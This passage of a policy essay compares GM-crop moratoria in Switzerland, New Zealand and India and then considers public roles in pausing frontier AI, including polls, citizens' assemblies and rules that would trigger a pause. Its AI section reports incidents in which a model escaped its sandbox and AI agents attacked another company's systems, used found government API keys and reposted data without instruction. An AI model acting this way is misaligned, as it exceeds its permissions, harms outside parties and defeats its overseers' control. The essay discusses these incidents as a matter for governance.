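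The Swiss government asked to extend the genetic engineering moratorium by five years instead of two, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* reports that parliament approved the extension in June 2025, so the ban now runs until the end of 2030.

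### Gene editing changes the argument

Biologists can now alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Some of the resulting plants are indistinguishable from what ordinary breeding could produce. Swiss law still counts plants altered this way as genetically modified, so the moratorium covers them, though nobody had them in mind in 2005.

The European Parliament approved looser rules on 17 June 2026, under which the EU will treat a gene-edited plant like a conventional one if its changes are limited and ordinary breeding could have produced them. The seed must carry a label, but the food need not. Plants that resist weedkillers or pests cannot qualify. naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques* compares this with the Swiss draft law, which was still unfinished at that point. The draft requires an environmental risk assessment for every gene-edited plant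 and requires that consumers be able to recognise the products.

Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, reported that both Swiss camps responded by demanding action. Opponents want the government to develop tests and inspect imports, because Swiss law forbids undeclared GM products. Scienceindustries, which represents chemical, drug and life-science companies, argues that the draft law would make the techniques much harder to use in practice. Opponents also tried to force another national vote but, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*, collected only about 96,200 valid signatures, just under 4,000 too few. They dispute the count and have filed a criminal complaint over signatures they believe are missing.

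### New Zealand's moratorium ends on time

In 2000, New Zealand's government appointed a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, on genetic modification. The main scientific and commercial organisations agreed not to apply to release GM organisms while the inquiry was under way. The commission took 14 months and held 50 public meetings, workshops and hui (Māori gatherings), according to Scoop's *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*. More than 10,000 members of the public sent written submissions. Robertson, writing for the trade site just-food, reported that the commission cost about NZ$6 million and that 90% of the submissions expressed concern.

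The people who wrote in were self-selected, and their concern did not necessarily mean opposition. The commissioners did not count the letters as votes. In July 2001 they rejected both a GM-free New Zealand and unrestricted use of genetic modification. Their main conclusion was that the country should "keep its options open" and proceed carefully (BioCentury's *NZ releases genetic modification report* quotes it at more length). The report of the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification (2001) covers scientific risk as well as cultural, ethical and spiritual issues, the companies behind the technology, and whether anyone needs it.

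The New Zealand Ministry for the Environment explains that the voluntary GM moratorium was extended to 31 October 2001 to give ministers time to consider the report. Parliament then banned most applications for release for two years while officials wrote stricter rules. An opinion article in the New Zealand Herald recalled that the newspaper had warned against an indefinite moratorium. Scoop's *New GM legislation in force as moratorium expires* (2003) reported that the ban expired automatically in October 2003, as the new rules took effect.

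More than 20 years after the moratorium ended, New Zealand farmers had still not grown a GM crop commercially. In December 2024, the government introduced a bill to relax the rules, but the parties in the governing coalition disagreed about it. In 2026, Newstalk ZB's *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision* reported that experts still disagreed about how a change would affect trade.

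### Why pauses last

Objections about ownership, ethics or the kind of farming a country wants explain why people stay opposed to a technology, but not why a government keeps a ban in place. Safety evidence cannot resolve these objections, which is one explanation for why moratoria last. It fits Switzerland well, because most of the lower house backed an extension six months before the safety findings came out. It also fits India, where Ramesh was worried about Monsanto as well as toxins. But New Zealand had the same disagreements, and its moratorium ended even though they were unresolved.

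Political risk explains more, because a minister who ends a pause will be blamed if something goes wrong, whereas few voters will complain about losing a crop they have never seen. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, warned during the 2025 debate that "we only lose trust once on these issues", according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*, published on a campaign site. Each extension also looks like a small step, even if the total is large. If a parliament has an 80% chance of extending a four-year pause each time it expires, the pause will last 20 years on average.

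New Zealand's government faced the same risk and let the moratorium end anyway. The Green Party had made an extension its condition for supporting any government after the 2002 election, but Labour won enough support from other parties to govern without the Greens. Labour also had new rules ready, so it could present the end of the moratorium as the start of strict regulation. The Swiss parliament had no such law in 2025 and extended its moratorium partly to avoid a gap in the rules. An end date therefore seems to work only if the government has replacement rules ready.

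Market pressures may also keep out a technology that the law allows. New Zealand sells much of its farm produce abroad, and exporters feared losing customers who wanted GM-free food. In Britain, ministers approved one GM maize after GM Nation?, but its maker withdrew it before it reached farmers. Approved GM foods have been legal in Switzerland throughout the moratorium, but shops have sold hardly any. Regulation was also strict and expensive in all these places, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the market.

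Indian farmers are good evidence that the market for a contested crop does not always close. By 2010 more than 90% of the country's cotton growers used Bt cotton, and Bangladeshi farmers took up Bt brinjal quickly. India's moratorium on Bt brinjal was therefore holding back a crop that many farmers would probably have planted, whereas a Swiss farmer who could legally grow GM wheat might not have found a buyer. AI is more like Indian cotton than Swiss wheat because very many people already use it. Customers would be unlikely to keep an AI pause going once the law stopped requiring it.

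### Respecting the public, or leaving it stuck

The Swiss moratorium seems to reflect what the public wants. Voters approved it in every canton, and only a quarter of consumers in NRP 59's research would buy GM food. Opponents could also have forced a referendum on each extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but no such vote took place. The biotechnology industry could have paid for a campaign, so it probably expected to lose.

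Waiting can also preserve a choice. India can approve Bt brinjal later, but if the gene spreads into local varieties, the country may be unable to remove it. This argument is weaker for a crop such as maize in Switzerland, which has no wild relatives there. Waiting may also do little economic harm. The Swiss committee found that the moratorium had no noticeable effect on the economy. But the committee was proposing an extension at the time, and economic statistics cannot capture the value of a crop that nobody developed. Farming is also such a small part of the Swiss economy that even a serious loss to farmers might not show up in national figures.

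If the results from Bangladesh apply in India, farmers there have spent more than a decade spraying more insecticide and losing more of their crop than they needed to. Ramesh accepted that pesticides were damaging people's health in parts of Punjab, but he preferred to address this through farming without chemical pesticides, and pointed to about 600,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh who used none. His argument works only if that alternative spreads, so a government that blocks one way of reducing harm should check whether the way it prefers is reaching the people affected.

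A moratorium can also discourage research it formally allows. *Bleak Prospects for Research in GMP in Switzerland (2017)* argues that Swiss law, written to protect the public from GM plants, also hampers the scientists who study them. Companies have little reason to develop a plant for a country where they cannot sell it. Publicly funded researchers are left to produce the evidence, which politicians may then call incomplete. Opponents of the Swiss ban predicted in 2005 that researchers would leave. This is plausible, but evidence of obstacles to research does not show how many left.

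Other countries may also object to a moratorium. The United States and Canada called the 2021–22 extension protectionist and argued that it broke world trade rules. The Swiss government has said since 2004 that nobody can be certain whether a moratorium breaks those rules.

The Swiss moratorium is much easier to defend than the Indian one because Swiss voters chose it and elected politicians had to justify each extension in public. Indian politicians never had to vote on whether to continue theirs, even if farmers' needs or the evidence changed.

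### What a usable exit condition says

Someone who reads an exit condition years later should be able to tell whether it has been met. The three moratoria suggest that it needs to state at least the following:

- The date on which the pause ends or a decision is due, and what happens if nobody acts. South Korea's pause at Shin-Kori had a fixed end, while India's continues by default.
- The studies required, who will carry them out and pay for them, and what result would count as safe enough.
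- How anyone will measure public acceptance, if that is part of the test. In Switzerland, 25% of consumers would buy GM food but 80% wanted the freedom to choose it, so a requirement for "majority support" could fail or succeed depending on the question.
- Which rules will apply afterwards, and who has to write them by when.
- Who may extend the pause, for how long, and on what grounds.
- Who decides whether the pause covers a new technique, such as gene editing.

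Ramesh could have written such a condition in 2010 from the material he already had. A hypothetical version might have banned sales of Bt brinjal until 1 March 2013. Six months before that date, the National Institute of Nutrition would publish a study of long-term health effects, using a method it had announced in advance. The national gene bank would collect local varieties from the 134 districts it had identified as rich in local varieties. If the study found no harm and the collection was complete, varieties from public institutes could go on sale. If the study found harm, the ban would stay. If either task was unfinished, the minister could extend the ban once, for a year, but would have to explain the delay to parliament.

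This would not satisfy people who oppose all GM crops, and no study could. Starting with public varieties, as Ramesh suggested, would address some of the concern about Monsanto. People who object to the technology on principle need a different procedure, such as a vote, because a condition about toxicity only leads them to look for new doubts about it.

The default matters most when one side can delay the work. If a pause continues until the studies are finished, opponents gain from every postponed trial, as India's reluctant states did. A company that holds the safety data gains by releasing it slowly if the pause lapses on a fixed date. A government can reduce both incentives to delay by paying an independent body to do the studies and giving it the right to demand the data. It can also make the default depend on who caused the delay. A developer who withholds data would then prolong the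 pause, and a state that blocks an approved trial would lose its say over when the pause ends.

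## A public role in pausing frontier AI

By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, most Americans told pollsters they wanted it too, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its own training. But no national government seems to have ordered a pause in frontier AI or asked its citizens whether there should be one.

### Who has called for a pause, and who has paused

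In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Requiring buy-in would give the public a veto, which none of the later calls did. But the statement has the same weakness as India's condition for releasing Bt brinjal, because nobody has the job of measuring the consensus or the buy-in.

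The next big appeal was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed it in July 2026, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and by September it had over 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, so that the option would exist if anyone needed it. This request was narrower than a call for a slowdown, which is how people often describe it.

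Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

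1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators. Neither he nor Amodei was endorsing a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

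OpenAI has paused training on its own authority. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that halt to July. OpenAI announced another halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026). It later gave the dates of this pause as 20 September to 1 October in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), so outsiders learned of the pause only after it had begun. The company itself decided when to stop,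 which safeguards were sufficient and when they were in place. On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Governments took different positions. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

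Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions on AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, while Britain holds the presidency. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's contents. None of these measures would pause frontier AI or give the public a role in deciding whether to pause it.

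### Support for a pause depends on the question

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026, with their wording.

| Poll | Dates | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | How people judge the pace at which Americans are taking up AI (the pollster's phrase was "the use of artificial intelligence") | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
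| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Whether US companies should stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
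| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

Only CBS and Quinnipiac offered a halt as a separate answer, and Quinnipiac found two and a half times as much support for it. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked about stopping until someone can evaluate a system's safety, which sounds temporary and reasonable, whereas CBS's "stop development" could mean permanently. Quinnipiac also asked only about "powerful" systems. The news may also have mattered, since OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites while Quinnipiac was conducting interviews. Separating these explanations would require asking both questions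 of the same sample in the same week.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn't in* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll for The Wall Street Journal in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Support for a halt is therefore 12%, 30% or 63%, depending on the poll, and an advocate could accurately quote any of these figures. The question that produced the 63% also combined two proposals, so someone worried about a local data centre's water use might have said yes to both.

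The polls do show that a large majority is uneasy about the speed of AI, and already was in January, before the summer's incidents. The unease is bipartisan. In three of the four polls that published figures by party, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats.

But none of the five polls asked whether the United States should stop if China did not, how long a pause should last or who should end it. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give "only broad indicators" of what the public would think of particular proposals. The five polls also surveyed only Americans, who are about one in 25 of the people a worldwide race would affect.

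### How frontier AI differs from crops, reactors and waste

South Korea could carry out its citizens' verdict on the Shin-Kori reactors because a state-run company was building them. Private companies develop frontier AI, and an American developer needs no licence to begin a training run, so officials have no application to refuse. The finding that a government which promises to obey a public verdict can do so within days therefore applies less well to AI. Cambridge's council was able to stop some research at Harvard and MIT, which were also private, because a public health law allowed it to. Legislators would first have to give someone a similar power over AI.

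A training run also has no single location whose residents could consent to it. The searches for waste sites showed that people become more willing to accept a facility if they can refuse it. That lesson applies to a data centre but hardly at all to the model a company trains there, because running the model in another county would not make people who fear it any safer.

Citizens in earlier consultations reached sensible conditions after both sides had explained the evidence to them. Secrecy makes this harder with AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence. At Shin-Kori, the two sides disagreed about costs and safety, but the reactors were of a known type. When METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That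 may be a good reason, but a citizens' jury would still be hearing from a developer that could not show it the evidence, and critics might be able to argue only from what the company had chosen to publish.

In Cambridge, a seven-month delay and strict rules did not drive away the biotechnology industry, but competition makes this less reassuring for AI. A biologist who waited until 1977 to clone a gene could still clone it. If AI helps to build better AI, a company that stops for seven months may fall behind by much more than seven months' work, and its rivals know this. States have the same fear. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", whereas hardly anyone saw genetically modified aubergines as a race that countries had to win.

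Politicians have been able to extend moratoria on GM crops at little political risk because few voters miss a product they have never had. The same reasoning partly applies to a pause on training larger AI models. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but those users would keep the existing models and lose only improvements they had not yet seen. A pause might therefore last longer than the number of users suggests, particularly if developers kept improving their products in ways that it did not cover.

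Speed is probably the difference that most weakens the historical evidence. Ignace took 14 years to reach agreement and Canada's national dialogue on waste took three, but deep rock does not change in that time. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before. A briefing booklet on what the best models can do could be out of date by the time participants vote, so allowing more time for discussion, which helped in almost every earlier case, now has a drawback.

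### An assembly as a witness between rivals

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global assembly with a role that no earlier mini-public has had. They think AI companies and governments are in a "stag hunt". In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and chase a hare only if they expect another hunter to. The stag represents a shared slowdown that makes AI safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country gains by racing.

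Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rivals do, and slowing down while any rival races at 0. With one rival, slowing down has the higher expected value if the rival is more than 75% likely to slow down too, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The company will race, even though all five companies would prefer a shared slowdown. If something raised its confidence in each rival to 95%, the chance would be about 81% and it would slow down.

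Landemore and Tang want that confidence to come from verification and from a witness whom all the rivals believe. Embedded evaluators would provide some of the verification, but the companies would hire them and set the risk thresholds themselves, which cannot reassure a competitor, let alone its government. An assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and belongs to no company or state might be more believable.

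The argument depends on the payoffs assigned to each outcome. If a government values winning alone at 5, more than the shared slowdown, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever anyone else does, so trust does not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead gained by racing could ruin everyone, including the leader, so nobody should value it so highly. They may be right about the risk, but the payoffs in the game depend on what Trump and Xi Jinping believe about it.

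An assembly is also poorly suited to the job of a witness, which is to report whether companies are keeping to an agreement. Ordinary people cannot find that out by deliberating, so they would depend on the evaluators for every fact. They could instead act as a jury, hearing the evaluators' evidence in public and judging whether a company had broken the agreement. That would be worth having, provided the evaluators could speak freely. It is much more doubtful that Beijing would accept the jury's verdict or let its own citizens join without supervision. In the historical cases, a mini-public had influence when an authority had promised to listen, and an assembly independent of every government would begin without such a promise.

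### Three tiers at three speeds

Landemore's other proposal starts with speed. She would prefer an assembly that meets in person, but thinks there may be no time for one, so Landemore suggests three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. A consultation run by language models, through the companies' own chatbots, which would produce a draft statement within months of what people want AI to do and never do. It would report regional differences instead of averaging them away.
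2. A worldwide online deliberation in which people talk to one another, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace what came before.

If time runs out, there is at least a draft. If it does not, better methods take over.

A large number of replies does not correct for self-selection. If worried users are more likely to answer, they will be over-represented whether there are 1,000 replies or 100 million. The sample could equally under-represent worried people, because those who avoid chatbots out of distrust of AI would never see the question, and they are among the most likely to want a pause. Landemore accepts that the fastest tier would have "limited legitimacy" and compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and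 later generations corrected. The comparison is partly fair, but in some countries that correction took more than a century.

She also acknowledges that the summarising models have their own values. The Economist compared 25 models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, and found that the models' views were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some were more secular or individualist than any society. She suggests having several models argue with each other and record the positions they abandon. This would make the summary easier to check, but a few companies would still control all the models.

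The record suggests that framing is another risk, because whoever writes a draft decides what later participants react to. Germany's organisers, for example, started with weedkiller-tolerant crops and left critics to argue about side effects. If the chatbots' draft covered what AI is "for" but did not mention a halt, the third-tier assemblies would have to reopen a question that the draft had treated as settled. An organiser could prevent this by including a pause in the options from the first week.

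According to Landemore, a country that refused to take part would miss out on joint safety research, favourable access to chips and diplomatic credibility. These losses could matter to a middle-sized country but would matter much less to the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

### Dividing the work

A national assembly could take a smaller role that fits its speed. Citizens are well suited to deciding how much risk to accept from a dangerous technology and for what benefits, and to judging after an incident or emergency whether everyone behaved properly. Specialists should find out what went wrong in an incident, because that work needs expertise and speed and may involve details that would help an attacker. Officials have to act at once in an emergency, but an assembly can set rules beforehand for what they may and must do.

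CoRWM worked similarly, with specialists scoring the options for nuclear waste and others supplying the weights. But facts and values do not separate neatly, as the misleading safety score for geological disposal showed. An assembly on AI would need non-voting specialists present to explain what a "dangerous capability" is.

Officials could also abuse the arrangement. If they alone decide whether an incident has happened, they can avoid triggering the public's rules by deciding that none has. The later review gives them a reason to be careful, but only if the reviewers can see the evidence and parliament has written the limits into law.

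### A citizens' track at the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give communities a regular place in international talks. About 30 organisations support it, including the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They want local groups to discuss AI and contribute their views to a worldwide deliberation, with the results of the local and worldwide discussions going to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

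CoRWM's discussion guide, which 568 groups used, suggests that a kit like this can reach people who would never apply to join an assembly. But the groups volunteer, so their views would not measure public opinion, and the UN talks they would feed into cannot order a pause. The campaign gives participants a way to be heard in a forum where governments and companies already speak. It would benefit a good deal from being tied to a scheduled decision, such as the adoption of the Manchester Compact.

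| Proposal | Could participants ask for a halt? | Who takes part | Link to a decision | What would end a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent global assembly | Yes, since its subject is the pace | People chosen to reflect humanity's diversity | None yet, so it relies on trust and publicity | Enough time to make AI safe, which nobody has defined |
| Three tiers | Yes, if the first draft leaves room | Chatbot users, then online groups, assemblies and voters | Depends on governments' promises, with no legal force | Not specified |
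| Divided work | Yes, as a limit set beforehand | One national assembly | Strong if parliament adopts the limits | The assembly can decide in advance |
| Citizens' Track | If a community raises it | Local groups and a worldwide deliberation | Advice to UN talks | Not specified |

### An assembly that starts in September

Suppose a government had responded to Amodei's essay by convening a citizens' assembly on 14 September 2026. The durations here are invented and rather optimistic.

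| Stage | Weeks | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint neutral organisers and agree on the question | 3 | 5 October |
| Send invitations, hold the lottery and prepare the briefing | 6 | 16 November |
| Hold three weekends of meetings | 5 | 21 December |
| Write the report and get the government's reply | 2 | 4 January 2027 |

Three weekends is a realistic minimum for a citizens' assembly. Snohomish County, near Seattle, recently asked 40 randomly chosen residents how its government should use AI. Over three weekends, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They spent over 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. The French climate convention needed seven long weekends.

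OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), was already on sale when this imaginary assembly began. The company's 11-day pause would have begun and ended before the organisers had agreed on the question, and the company would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone received an invitation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, at about the time the members would first have met. By the time they reported, they would have been giving advice about a model that OpenAI had already replaced. If the assembly had taken 11 months, the average for the OECD's assemblies, its report would have arrived in August 2027, and OpenAI might have released another three or four models by then.

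So an assembly cannot decide whether to pause a particular model unless somebody stops the model first. It can decide what should trigger a pause, before anyone knows which model will do it. Members who had met in the spring of 2026 might have left instructions like these:

- If an evaluator reports that a model has entered an outside computer system without permission, its developer must stop training that model and anything more capable within 24 hours.
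- The pause lasts 60 days. Training may then resume unless the regulator publishes a finding that the fault remains, in which case it may extend the pause once, for another 60 days.
- The developer must give the evaluator its records within ten days. Each day of delay adds a day to the pause.
- The members meet again within six months to judge whether the developer, the evaluator and the regulator kept to these rules.

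Under these rules, a pause that began on 20 September would have lasted until at least 19 November, not 1 October. Outsiders would have had time to check the new safeguards, which they could hardly have done in 11 days. But the rules might not have applied. In one of the cases that OpenAI disclosed, agents found developer keys to a Department of Education data service and used them to collect information that was public anyway. In another, agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. Using the keys arguably counts as entry without permission, but the reposting does not, although it may be just as good a sign that a model is ignoring its instructions. Members would need to work through a dozen cases like these before settling on their wording, and a regulator would still face one they had not foreseen.

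A standing body could react faster than a new assembly. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 citizens who would serve two years after three months of training. The council would choose among constitutions for AI models, but its members could also meet within days of an incident. After a year, they would know far more than the members of a new assembly. They would also be less like the public they came from, and easier to lobby because every company would know their names.

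### Objections to giving the public a say

Some critics argue that ordinary people know too little about AI to decide whether developers should pause, and on technical questions they are right. Forty residents cannot work out over a weekend whether a model is concealing its abilities, and a badly informed panel could easily halt something harmless or approve something dangerous. But experts cannot settle the matter either. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept, and at present the chief executives of AI companies do. Their expertise is in building AI, which gives them no special claim to decide how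 much danger other people should live with.

The objection that rivals would not stop is harder to answer. If one country's citizens vote for a pause and its companies obey, a less careful developer may reach the most dangerous systems first. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside competing companies, but agreement may be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui.

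One reply is to make the pause conditional. Citizens could recommend that their country's companies stop if other countries' companies do, and say what proof of this they would accept. This would not commit any country to stopping alone, and it would give a government something specific to offer in negotiations. Trump and Xi have agreed to share information on AI dangers, so governments have at least one channel for such an offer. But a conditional pause may never begin, so it will do little to reassure people who think the danger is a year away.

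A short pause by one country could also make sense if it has a comfortable lead. Trump opposes slowing down because the United States is "leading China by a lot", but a large lead makes a pause less risky. This holds only if the lead is real and the pause is much shorter than the lead, because rivals' engineers and spies would keep working throughout.

Finally, companies could use consultation as cover for continued training. A forum takes months and generates favorable publicity, and a company could say throughout that it is listening to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the related objection that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race he proposes to slow, and that it is about to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes that slowing down would give society more time for "necessary public deliberations", but neither his three steps nor the five principles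 for legislation he published in November include any.

The companies' record partly supports the suspicion. They have never used their forums to ask whether to build more capable models, and Anthropic has not regularly trained models on the public's principles. But refusing all help from companies would give up the only channels that reach a billion people, and an assembly needs the companies' evidence. They could supply money, data and witnesses, as long as somebody else wrote the question, chose the participants and published the findings.

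A company that wanted to prove its critics wrong could commit to acting on the public's verdict before knowing what it was. OpenAI, for example, could announce before inviting anyone what verdict would make it stop a training run and for how long. If it declined, the people it invited could reasonably conclude that it wanted only their opinion of its products.
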